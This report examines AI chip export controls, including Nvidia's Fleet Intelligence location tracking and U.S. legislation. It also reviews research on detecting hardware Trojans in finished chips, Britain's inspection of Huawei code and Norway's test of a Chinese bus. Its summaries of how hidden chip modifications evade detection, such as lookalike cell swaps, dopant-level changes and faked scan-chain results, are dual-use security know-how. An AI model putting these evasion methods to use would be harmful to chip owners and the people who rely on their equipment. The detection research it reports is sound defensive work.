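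A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The article also claims that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale. That looks too strong now that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, but the example still holds.

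CSET also suggests letting companies try different methods before BIS settles on one. Nvidia's programme could serve as such a trial. But CSET recommends that a third party run the service, and Nvidia runs it itself. Nvidia also earns money from the customers whose chips it would have to report as missing. A foreign buyer might worry instead that Nvidia would report too much to please Washington.

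### What Nvidia told Foster

Foster, who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately accepted that the bill's checks were technically possible. He said the company's representatives never put this in writing, but their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to comment or confirm the account.

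Foster is the only source for the quotation, and he has an interest in showing that his bill is practical. But what it says is easy to believe. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that Nvidia had acknowledged that a system for sending "limited telemetry", including a chip's location, would be feasible. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that Nvidia said its chips could already gather such data. When Nvidia announced its software in December 2025, it confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss whether this could prevent smuggling.

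By staying silent, Nvidia therefore concealed less about the technology than about its politics. Its trade association was calling the proposed mandates "potentially infeasible" while Nvidia was developing a product that did much of what they required. Even if the association meant only that determined smugglers could defeat the checks, legislators might reasonably have understood the phrase differently.

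### From optional to compulsory

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence if they are outside the United States, so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported a narrower condition that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

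The announcement came while American authorities were investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, had smuggled chips to China.

Nvidia has not said when neoclouds must comply, which chips the rule covers or what happens to a company that refuses. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia also hasn't said whether BIS will receive data outside audits. These gaps make the rule hard to assess. If a company that refuses loses only its partner status, the rule is a commercial incentive, but if Nvidia stops selling it chips, it may have no real choice.

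Making the software compulsory should make it more useful against smuggling, because a smuggler would not enrol stolen chips in an optional service. If buyers have to enrol their chips at the start, investigators can look into any chip that later stops reporting. An ordinary fault or a broken connection would look the same at first, so Nvidia would need people to follow up these cases.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee about the software on 3 December. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling". He promised to share information with the government. He also wrote that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. He added that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's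 role in geopolitics clearly enough.

The senators had their own doubts about Nvidia. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Tim Scott, the chairman, asking whether "supposedly American companies" could hold such sensitive technology without perpetual oversight. Scott also complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A location check would not detect this use, because the chips are where they should be.

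### Whether Nvidia changed its position

Nvidia has kept to what it wrote about kill switches in 2025, since Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a chip, and the operator installs it knowingly and can read the agent's code. Its statement that the chips contain no hardware tracking technology also remains defensible because the tracking happens in software, although attestation uses keys built into the chips. Some readers have missed this distinction, and the headline above Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, called the software "hardware-level location tracking".

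Nvidia's position on consent changed. In August 2025 it defended software that was optional, controlled by the customer and useful to the customer. A neocloud that must run the agent still knows about it but has much less freedom to refuse, and the stated purpose is now to satisfy an American regulator's audits. Nvidia could reasonably reply that suppliers often set conditions of sale and that an exporter has a duty to prevent diversion. But in 2025 it had treated the customer's control as what distinguished a helpful tool from a harmful one.

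The rule also falls between the two cases that DQIndia distinguished, a commercial tool that buyers might accept and a legal mandate that they would distrust. No statute yet compels Nvidia to require the software, but Nvidia announced it while promising to work with Congress and the administration. Foreign customers may well see little difference between the rule and a legal mandate, and they will also notice that American neoclouds do not have to run the software.

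### How customers and Beijing could read it

The software may matter less to buyers in Southeast Asia than the export rules introduced alongside it. In November, BIS began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a regional hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin worried that the rules were "vilifying an entire region" and delaying honest customers who had already passed background checks. But he said that if promising to run Fleet Intelligence would help get chips approved, "by all means, we're going to do it".

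That view comes from an American seller, but it suggests that buyers will share some information in exchange for reliable supply, as supporters of the Chip Security Act predicted. However, Nvidia hasn't promised reliable supply in return for information, and it cannot grant export licences itself.

When people rent chips from a neocloud, however, the operator accepts the software on their behalf. In Germany, *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten* (Seyfferth, 2026) discussed what data the service collects and what tenants should clarify. A tenant might ask, for instance, how long Nvidia keeps the usage data and whether the operator will hand it over in an audit.

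In July 2025, the Chinese regulator called Nvidia's tracking technology mature. Beijing can now claim that this was partly right, because Nvidia has since offered a version of the technology commercially as Fleet Intelligence. The product doesn't support the regulator's other suggestions, that Nvidia had a mature remote shutdown or that the H20 had a backdoor. Operators install its software agent and can remove it, so it is not evidence of hidden access in a chip.

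Nvidia's recent statements about its loyalties would give Chinese officials better grounds for suspicion. Huang told the Senate that the American government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is "to comply fully". Nvidia has also created a global intelligence team, with staff who previously worked in government, that will cooperate with the American intelligence community. This may be prudent for a company accused of helping China, but it will hardly reassure a foreign government that already feared Washington's power over Nvidia.

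Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip could connect. Nvidia's current software contains no such check, and a separate law would have to create one. Still, customers who accept tracking today have some reason to expect that they will be asked to accept licensing later.

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would be most exposed by the data alone. Fleet Intelligence could show Nvidia how many chips were working together, how hard and for how long, though not the company's models. The published list of data it collects does not include tenants' names, but an American investigator who already knew the tenant's name could learn a lot from the usage data.

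## Experiments on finding hidden changes in finished chips

Operators can read the code of Nvidia's location agent before they install it, but they cannot read the circuits of the chips it monitors. A suspicious buyer would want to know whether those circuits contain something Nvidia did not disclose, such as a kill switch. After more than a decade of work, researchers can find most changes that a dishonest factory might make to an honest design, at least on small chips with fairly large features. Their experiments are much less useful for finding a function that the designer hid, and nobody appears to have published a full inspection of a leading AI processor.

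### Where a change can enter a chip

A chip begins as a set of design files that give the shape of every layer. The designer draws some of the circuits and buys others as ready-made blocks. A factory makes the chips from the files, packaging firms mount them, couriers deliver them, and the designer supplies the firmware. Someone could make a hidden change at any of these stages. The most thorough check in the experiments is to photograph a finished chip and compare it with its design files, but this can reveal only changes made after the files were complete.

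| Stage | Possible change | Would comparing the chip with its design files expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The company or an employee adds a hidden function | No, because the files contain it too |
| Purchased circuit blocks | A supplier hides a function in a block | No, for the same reason |
| Transfer to the factory and manufacture | Someone alters the files or the circuits | Often |
| Packaging and delivery | Someone substitutes a different chip | Usually |
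| Firmware | Someone with the signing key issues altered code | No, because the circuits stay the same |

Substitution is a real problem even with ordinary goods. The hardware designer Andrew Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, describes dissolving the casings of memory cards that all carried the same brand and capacity, and finding a variety of chips inside. (This is not Nvidia's Jensen Huang.)

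China's regulator accused Nvidia, not the factory that makes its chips, so its suspicion belongs in the rows of the table marked "No". Most of the experiments assume that the designer is honest. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) assume the original layout has no backdoors and look for changes made during manufacturing or transport. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) likewise exclude dishonest employees of the designer, subverted design software and malicious purchased blocks. That makes sense for a company checking its factory, but a foreign buyer may distrust the company itself.

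### Tests that leave the chip closed

The cheapest test is to give a chip some inputs and check its outputs, which manufacturers do routinely to find defects. But an attacker can make a hidden circuit wait for a rare trigger, and a modern chip has too many possible inputs to try them all. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) warned that testing after manufacture can miss such changes. Dorschel and colleagues cite *A2* as evidence that a malicious change can be extremely small and confined to one spot on the chip.

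Chips also contain a built-in test called a scan chain. It links the chip's registers, which hold its working data, so that a tester can load a pattern of ones and zeros, let the circuits process it and read out the result. In *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a 2024 post on his blog bunnie studios, Huang explains that a malicious circuit could defeat this test by detecting when it is under way and giving correct results until it ends. Few buyers could run the test, because chip companies keep the test patterns secret and often disable the scan chain permanently before they sell the chip.

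Another approach is to measure a chip's power use, timing or electromagnetic emissions, since an extra circuit draws current and may slow signals down. The tester compares the measurements with those from a reference chip that is known to be clean. Becker (2013) said in a conference talk that it is unclear where anyone would get such a chip. If the designer put the same hidden function in every copy, no clean copy exists.

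*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a method that needs no reference chip because it looks for statistical anomalies in a chip's own emissions. In tests on small encryption circuits with four different hardware Trojans, the method clearly separated the emissions of an active Trojan from normal ones. But a kill switch that stays dormant until a crisis might produce no anomalies for such a method to detect.

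A hidden change need not add any circuitry. In 2013 Becker and three colleagues modified the design of the random number generator in one family of Intel processors by altering only the chemical treatment that gives existing transistors their electrical properties. According to the passage quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, the altered circuit "appears legitimate on all wiring layers" and resists detailed optical inspection. Huang adds that most forms of inspection, including ordinary electron microscopy, would miss it. Dorschel and colleagues note that special electron-microscope techniques can make such treatment visible, but expect them to be costly and difficult to apply evenly across a whole chip.

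These experiments show what an attacker could do but provide little evidence of how often anyone does it. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) wrote that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. That was mildly reassuring, but few people were looking. In *IRIS*, a December 2024 talk, bunnie Huang said that the public hardly checks chips at all and that companies that do check keep quiet about problems because disclosure is bad for business.

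### Comparing microscope images with the design

Puschner and colleagues ran their experiment as a contest between two teams. One member, Thorben Moos, already had four chips he had designed, each made with a different generation of manufacturing technology (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, where smaller numbers mean smaller features). Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files, which produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and design.

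The changes involved cells, the small standard blocks of transistors that each perform one logical operation. In four places per chip, the silicon contained a working cell where the altered files showed only filler. In six others, it contained a different cell from the one in the files. The second team did not know exactly what to look for or where. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope, and used software to compare each cell with the files. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

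| Generation | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | About 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | About 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | About 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | About 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It also raised 517 false alarms, few enough for people to check by hand. Dust or debris caused 161 of them. Puschner said in Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* that a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on the 28 nm chip. The team hoped to catch the three changes it had missed by using a clean room, a microscope built for photographing chips and better software.

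Dorschel and colleagues tested part of that hope in 2026 by reanalysing the same images. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and combined up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise. Their software found every replaced cell in all four chips. It raised fewer false alarms about replaced cells than the original method on the 90 nm chip (30 instead of 136) and the 28 nm chip (91 instead of 343), but slightly more on the 40 nm chip (16 instead of 11). On the 65 nm chip it raised more than 5,000 instead of 6, because it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias.

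Moos had chosen the changes more or less at random, but a knowledgeable attacker would swap cells that look alike. Dorschel and colleagues therefore compared all pairs of cells that had the same width but different functions. Five pairs in the 28 nm set had identical patterns of vias, as did one pair each in the 90 nm and 40 nm sets. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. In most of these pairs, one cell outputs a 1 wherever the other outputs a 0. Sharper pictures of the vias would not distinguish the cells in an identical pair, because their vias are in the same places.

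A few swaps could be enough to do serious damage. Dorschel and colleagues changed the layout of a small processor and found that two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, disabled the check that keeps ordinary programs away from protected data. They did not manufacture the altered processor. The change would become obvious as soon as an ordinary program tried to reach protected data, and a version that stayed inactive until triggered would need many more swaps.

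Designers can avoid lookalike cells with little effect on the chip's design. When the researchers barred nine types of cell from their 28 nm design, its area, timing and power use each worsened by less than 0.05%. No two of the remaining cells looked identical, so a swap would be visible. But the designer must exclude the lookalikes before manufacture, which does little to help a buyer who already owns the chip. Dorschel and colleagues also predict that lookalikes will become more common as features shrink. This is plausible, though they had only one set of cells from each generation.

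### Infrared light and X-rays

Electron microscopy destroys the chip it examines, so Huang wanted a check that buyers could run on the chip they were going to use, after it was soldered to a circuit board. Silicon blocks visible light but lets infrared through at wavelengths above roughly 1,000 nanometres, and ordinary camera sensors can detect some of that light. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera, shone infrared at the back of a chip and photographed the reflection from the metal closest to the transistors.

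A manual version of this equipment costs less than €300. An automated one costs about €5,000 and can photograph a small chip in minutes. It cannot show details much smaller than a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre), so what it reveals depends heavily on the chip's generation. On a 130 nm chip, Huang has a reasonable chance of counting all the logic gates, the basic elements of a circuit. On a 22 nm chip, a gate may cover only a few pixels, and Huang can rule out additions larger than a couple of dozen flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit). On the most advanced chips, additions of hundreds of gates might go undetected.

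Huang proposes to combine infrared with the scan chain, because each covers a weakness of the other. A circuit needs extra gates to fake its answers during a scan, and the infrared image limits how many extra gates there can be. The combination is promising, but bunnie studios describes it as work in progress. The chip's maker would have to share its test patterns and leave the back of the silicon bare, since the method fails on chips in plastic packages. The infrared image alone would miss a change made only to the wires between gates. Huang estimates that detecting such a change takes equipment worth more than a million dollars, or new techniques.

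X-rays can reveal far more detail without cutting the chip open layer by layer. At the Swiss Light Source, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, researchers mapped a small piece of a commercial 7 nm chip in three dimensions, down to details of 4 nanometres. Fattaruso, in *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips*, reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, which could in theory fall to one hour. Aidukas, Phillips and Diaz (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, cite the ability to image intact chips as an advantage over electron microscopes. But a buyer would need access to one of the few such machines in the world, and would have to trust everyone who handled the chip on the way there and back.

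Laboratory equipment is improving too. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes an X-ray scan of about 1,200 cubic microns of a 130 nm chip that took just over 10 hours, down from about 240. The researchers think two hours would have been enough. Even so, scanning a slab of chip one millimetre square and 10 microns thick (10 million cubic microns) would take one machine more than nine years at the speed they achieved, or almost two years at the speed they think possible.

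AI may shorten some of this work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) reports that an AI agent at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States steered an X-ray beam to find the boundary between two regions of a chip, using live images to decide where to scan next. This could save researchers a lot of time when they know what they are looking for, but someone searching for an unknown change would still have to scan the whole chip.

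### How many chips a buyer would have to inspect

A buyer who cannot inspect every chip can inspect a random sample. Let *p* be the fraction of chips in a large delivery that contain a hidden change. Each chip in the sample has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean, so the probability that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the inspection always detects the change, the probability of finding at least one altered chip is therefore:

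1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1% of the chips in a delivery are altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of including at least one of them. The size of the delivery hardly matters as long as it is much larger than 300.

If the inspection recognises an altered chip with probability *d*, then *p* × *d* replaces *p* in the formula, so imperfect detection lowers the buyer's chance of finding the change. Puschner and colleagues found half of the replaced cells at 28 nm. If an inspection likewise caught half of the altered chips, the buyer's chance would fall to about 78%, and the buyer would need to inspect about 600 chips to bring it back to 95%. If it caught only one in ten, a sample of 300 would expose the change about 26% of the time.

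This calculation assumes that the inspection's misses are independent from chip to chip. In practice, an inspection that misses a change in one chip may miss it in all of them, as it would if the attacker had swapped two cells with identical vias. In that case, 3,000 clean results would be no more reassuring than 300.

The attacker also chooses *p*, the share of chips altered, and may rig only the products bound for certain customers, as Crypto AG did. If only one chip in 10,000 were altered, a sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including one. The buyer must also pick the sample after delivery, so that the supplier cannot fill it with clean chips. If the designer built the same function into every chip, any sample would contain it, and the difficulty would be recognising it.

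Inspection by electron microscope is also slow and expensive. Imaging and analysis took Puschner's team about 40 hours for the 28 nm chip, so 300 such chips would occupy one microscope for 12,000 hours, or more than 16 months. The inspection destroys the chips, so if each cost about $12,000, as Nvidia's H20 does, the buyer would also lose $3.6 million worth of hardware.

### Why an AI processor is harder to check than a security chip

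The experiment inspected less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* puts the density of advanced chips at more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At 100 million, an AI processor with 50 billion transistors would cover 500 square millimetres. At the speed of the 28 nm experiment, one microscope would need over two years to photograph that area, and fifty would need about 16 days. A government could buy that many, so time alone would not stop a determined state, although the processor's smaller features would require more detailed and therefore slower imaging.

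False alarms might be a greater burden. The original 28 nm inspection wrongly flagged about one cell in 4,000. At that rate, a processor with a billion cells would produce roughly 245,000 false alarms, and someone would have to check each one. Better software would reduce the number, but smaller features and more lookalike cells would increase it.

The secrecy of the design is a more basic obstacle than size. Without Nvidia's design files, a buyer has nothing to compare the images with. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) warns that interpreting such images without a trusted baseline becomes subjective and error-prone. Comparing several chips with one another might expose a factory that had altered some of them, but a function in Nvidia's own design would appear in every copy. If Nvidia handed over the files, the buyer could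 check whether the factory had followed them, but someone would still have to work out what billions of transistors do and whether any do something the manual omits.

Even a complete inspection of the circuits might not show whether a chip has a kill switch. A processor has legitimate reasons to slow down or stop, such as overheating, so a circuit that can halt the chip is not suspicious in itself. Whether it amounts to a kill switch depends on who can activate it, which may be determined by firmware, and the inspection would not cover later firmware updates.

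Experts sometimes fail to secure a chip design even when they can see and change all of it before manufacture. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, tried to harden 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even their best layouts still had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

A small security chip avoids many of these difficulties. It only has to store keys and do modest calculations, and Huang argues that a 22 nm or 28 nm process is fast enough for that. It has far fewer gates than an AI processor, and its designer can publish the design files, avoid lookalike cells and leave the back of the silicon bare. Proposals for jointly audited enforcement features could use the same advantages. Baochip (2025), a maker of open-source hardware, has packaged its Baochip-1x so that buyers can use Huang's infrared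 method to confirm that they haven't received a fake or a substitute. An infrared image can't verify every wire, but it gives the owner much better evidence of what is inside a working chip than the label on the package does.

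## How Britain inspected Huawei equipment and Norway tested Chinese buses

Western buyers have long suspected Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips, of much the same things that China suspects of Nvidia. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in England where security-cleared experts could read its source code. This gave them a chance to find functions that the designer itself had added. Comparing a chip with its design files cannot reveal such functions. The centre found hundreds of flaws but struggled for years to prove that British networks were running the code it had read. Britain then ordered Huawei out of its 5G networks, mainly because of American sanctions. In 2025 the Oslo transport operator Ruter ran a much smaller test on a Chinese electric bus and concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop it remotely.

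### A centre that Huawei paid for

Britain installed a lot of Huawei's equipment before starting to inspect it. In 2003 the telecoms company BT told officials that Huawei wanted to supply part of a £10 billion network upgrade. BT signed the contract in 2005 and started deploying the equipment in January 2007. Officials did not inform ministers until 2006, according to *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by the parliamentary Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's spies. The officials knew the government had the power to intervene but thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences would be too serious. In early 2008 the domestic intelligence service told the committee that the Chinese state might, in theory, exploit weaknesses in the equipment to get into BT's network.

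The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and ran the centre and paid all its costs, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). The staff were Huawei employees, but they needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications for Britain, sponsored their vetting, and the centre's managing director had worked at GCHQ for 40 years.

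Few people had both the skills and the background to pass. The board's *Annual Report 2016* records that 359 applications between April and December 2015 led to 12 job offers. The centre had 30 staff at the time and never grew much beyond 40.

The parliamentary committee objected that a "self-policing arrangement" was very unlikely to provide enough assurance or to be seen to do so, in a passage quoted in Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit, "the Cell"*. It wanted GCHQ to employ the inspectors. Kim Darroch, the prime minister's national security adviser, rejected that idea in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He argued that Huawei's own employees could get full access to its equipment, code and engineers, whereas outsiders would be hindered by the confidentiality agreements Huawei had signed with hundreds of suppliers. A foreign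 auditor of Nvidia's chips could face a similar obstacle, since chip designers also buy circuit blocks from other companies.

Darroch instead recommended an oversight board, which started work in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired it and a Huawei executive was the deputy chair. The other members came from government departments, Huawei's British business, the centre, and the telecoms companies BT and Vodafone. The board tried to work by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say, according to the terms of reference in the board's *Annual Report 2018*. Its reports were unanimous, so Huawei's representatives endorsed some severe criticism of their own company.

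The government also paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre. They examined budgets, hiring and whether Huawei delivered equipment on time, and repeatedly found no major concerns. But they did not assess the technical work, so their approval could not show that the inspections would catch a backdoor.

Huawei also took a risk by allowing the inspections. The centre normally reported each flaw at the same time to Huawei, the affected telecoms companies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ. But if a flaw was of national significance, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while Britain protected its networks, as it did in 2019. GCHQ spies as well as defends networks, and knowing about a flaw is useful for both. A chip designer that let a rival state's experts inspect its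 firmware would have to consider what they might do with a flaw before it was repaired.

### Was the inspected code the code in the network?

Inspectors read source code, but equipment runs a binary, the machine-readable file that a program called a compiler makes from the source code. A supplier could give the inspectors harmless source code and install a binary made from something else. However carefully the inspectors read, they would never notice. A reproducible build lets them check in four steps:

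1. The supplier hands over the complete source code, along with the compiler and settings it used.
2. The inspectors compile the code on a clean machine of their own.
3. They compare the result with the file that is installed in the network.
4. If the two match, whatever the inspectors learned from the source code also applies to the running program. If they differ, someone has to explain every difference.

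The Banbury centre aimed for a looser standard that it called binary equivalence, which allowed the two files to differ in ways that were easy to explain. Because Huawei's code was secret, outsiders could not repeat the comparison and had to trust the centre. A match also shows only that the inspectors have been reading the right code, not that the code is safe.

The centre first tried to match the files in 2011 and failed because it didn't have all the source code. The board's *Annual Report 2020* explained that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the code for features that British telecoms companies had bought. The reason sounds innocent, but inspectors cannot find a backdoor in code they never receive. In the meantime, Darroch's review described Huawei's cooperation as exemplary. Huawei promised in December 2016 to provide all the code, and appears to have done so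 since 2017.

Even with all the code, the centre had trouble because Huawei's process for compiling it was so disorderly. According to the board's *Annual Report 2019*, the machines Huawei used often contained leftovers from earlier jobs. Some of its compilers were out of date, and some could produce different files from the same source code. A company with such a process may not know exactly what is in its product, and a dishonest employee could hide a change in the mess.

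Auditors cannot reproduce the designer's signature on chip firmware without the signing key, but they can compile everything else and compare it with the signed file. They could then use remote attestation to check whether a particular chip is running that version, provided they trust the root of trust that produces the attestation. Without a reproducible build, attestation would only identify a file whose contents the auditors had never confirmed.

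### From "sufficiently mitigated" to "limited assurance"

In 2015 and 2016 the board advised that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated", and its 2017 report reached the same conclusion. The board also wrote in 2016 that early work on matching source code to binaries showed promise and that Huawei's code was improving but still below good industry practice. These conclusions now look too generous, because the centre had not yet matched any product's source code to its binaries and was missing some of the code.

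In July 2018 the board changed its advice and said it could offer "only limited assurance" that the risks were under control. Huawei and the centre had worked on four products from different parts of the business and had managed to build just one repeatably. The board had also learned that some products relied on another company's software that would lose normal support in 2020, well before the products were due to be retired.

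The 2019 report was much harsher. No British telecoms company had been able to use the one repeatable build, because it needed versions of other software that their networks didn't have. The centre had still not finished checking the other three. The centre and the NCSC agreed that Huawei should redesign its compiling process from scratch instead of continuing to patch it.

The board now described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's engineering. In 2018 the centre had evaluated 39 products and reported several hundred flaws and other problems to telecoms companies. One version of the software for a 4G base station contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions. Huawei cut this to six copies in a later version, which still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

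Some of the code was also misleading. Huawei's rules required programmers to use safe functions for copying data in memory, but in places programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called an unsafe one. Anyone searching the source code for unsafe functions could easily have missed these calls. The board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of correcting it.

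The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state was responsible for the defects. Darroch's review had also concluded that the flaws found by 2013 looked like genuine mistakes. These findings count against the idea that Huawei's products were full of crude backdoors, but they are weaker evidence against a single well-disguised one, because a spy could make a backdoor in such untidy code look like another mistake. An attacker can also use an accidental flaw just as well as a deliberate one.

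Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering, and parts of the work improved. By the 2020 report, the centre had matched source code to binaries for eight product builds. But Huawei had done this as a special project for Britain rather than as part of its normal process, so the NCSC doubted it would last. While repairing serious flaws in broadband equipment, Huawei had added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections.

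In 2019 Britain's four mobile networks were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, and the centre had to analyse all of them. Huawei said that the versions belonged to a global product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence of this and so could not rely on inspections in other countries. States that wanted to share the work of auditing a chip would need a guarantee that they were all receiving the same firmware, which Crypto AG's customers did not have.

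According to the board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei had fixed all the flaws that the centre reported in 2020 and again supplied eight builds that could be matched. It had also promised to do the same for every official release of the network products it sold in Britain. But the NCSC saw no overall improvement in software quality that year. About a quarter of the circuit boards that had contained the ageing third-party software were still in use and awaiting repair, more than two years after the board had called long-term reliance on that software unacceptable.

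Inspection gave Britain a detailed list of weaknesses and got many of them repaired. As far as the NCSC knew in 2020, nobody had exploited that year's flaws in Britain. The work took about 40 specialists and a cooperative supplier ten years. But chip firmware should be easier to audit than a whole range of telecoms products because there is less of it.

### Why Britain still removed Huawei

In January 2020, after two reports offering only limited assurance, the government allowed Huawei a restricted role in 5G. It kept the company out of the most sensitive parts of the networks and capped its share of the rest at 35%. The centre's work was one of the conditions. On 14 July the government reversed its decision and told telecoms companies to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of the year and remove what they already had by the end of 2027. Legally binding orders followed in 2022.

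American law had changed in those six months, but the centre had not discovered a backdoor. In May 2020 the United States extended its export rules so that factories anywhere needed an American licence to make chips designed by Huawei with American technology, which meant Huawei would have to redesign products around different chips. The NCSC then advised against buying certain products because it feared that it and the centre could no longer provide enough assurance about them.

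This explanation had a technical basis. The United States had put Huawei on its trade blacklist in May 2019, and the company had begun replacing American components. When the centre looked at some of the modified products later that year, it expected to need more effort and hardware expertise to reach the same level of confidence, which might have limited how many products Britain could use. Even the limited assurance it had given depended on inspectors knowing the existing equipment's faults well, and much of that knowledge would not apply to a new design.

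The inspectors' findings therefore mattered mostly because they left little room for further uncertainty. If the board had been confident in Huawei's engineering, ministers might have found it easier to accept new chips. But ministers already knew about the poor engineering in January, when they let Huawei stay, so the American rule looks like the decisive cause. Ministers also faced political pressure from the Trump administration, which wanted Britain to exclude Huawei, and from more than 30 MPs in the governing party, who had rebelled over the issue in March. The oversight board had no input into the 2020 decisions.

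The sanctions also hampered the inspectors. The centre was part of Huawei's British company, so the American blacklist applied to it, and it had trouble obtaining some testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a separate company that was not on the list. Anyone setting up a joint audit of chips would have to make sure that one government could not disrupt it in the same way.

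Australia banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018 without trying a similar centre. The Strategist's *Huawei*, published by an Australian think tank, accepted that the British approach seemed reasonable but argued that the first four reports showed how hard it was to check products well enough. It also pointed to Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. Inspecting Huawei's current code cannot remove that concern, because Beijing could later order the company to send out a harmful update. Chinese officials could make the same objection about Nvidia and the US government.

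### A Chinese bus inside a Norwegian mountain

Ruter, which is responsible for public transport in Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses in 2025: a new one from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. Ruter took the buses inside a mountain, where the rock blocked outside signals, to study their communications in isolation.

Ruter found that Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics. The connection ran over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card and reached the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The Dutch bus could not receive software updates over the air, so its manufacturer did not have this kind of access.

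Ruter based its concern that Yutong could stop a bus on the access the company already had, because a company that can replace the software in a power system can probably also make the system fail. Ruter did not catch Yutong stopping a bus or report a hidden command for doing so. It also found that the manufacturer could not drive the bus remotely, and that the bus's cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not send pictures to China.

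Yutong replied that it followed the laws of the countries where its buses ran. It said it stored data from its European vehicles in encrypted form at a data centre in Frankfurt, used the data only for maintenance and improvements, and let nobody see it without the customer's permission. Yutong addressed the worry about spying better than it addressed Ruter's main finding, because where it keeps its data has little to do with whether it can send a bus a harmful update.

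The comparison with the Dutch bus is also better evidence about connectivity than about nationality, because Ruter compared a new connected vehicle with an older one that had no remote updates. Many Western carmakers update their vehicles remotely too, so a newer European bus might have given its maker similar access. A Norwegian buyer could still reasonably worry less about the Dutch government than about China's.

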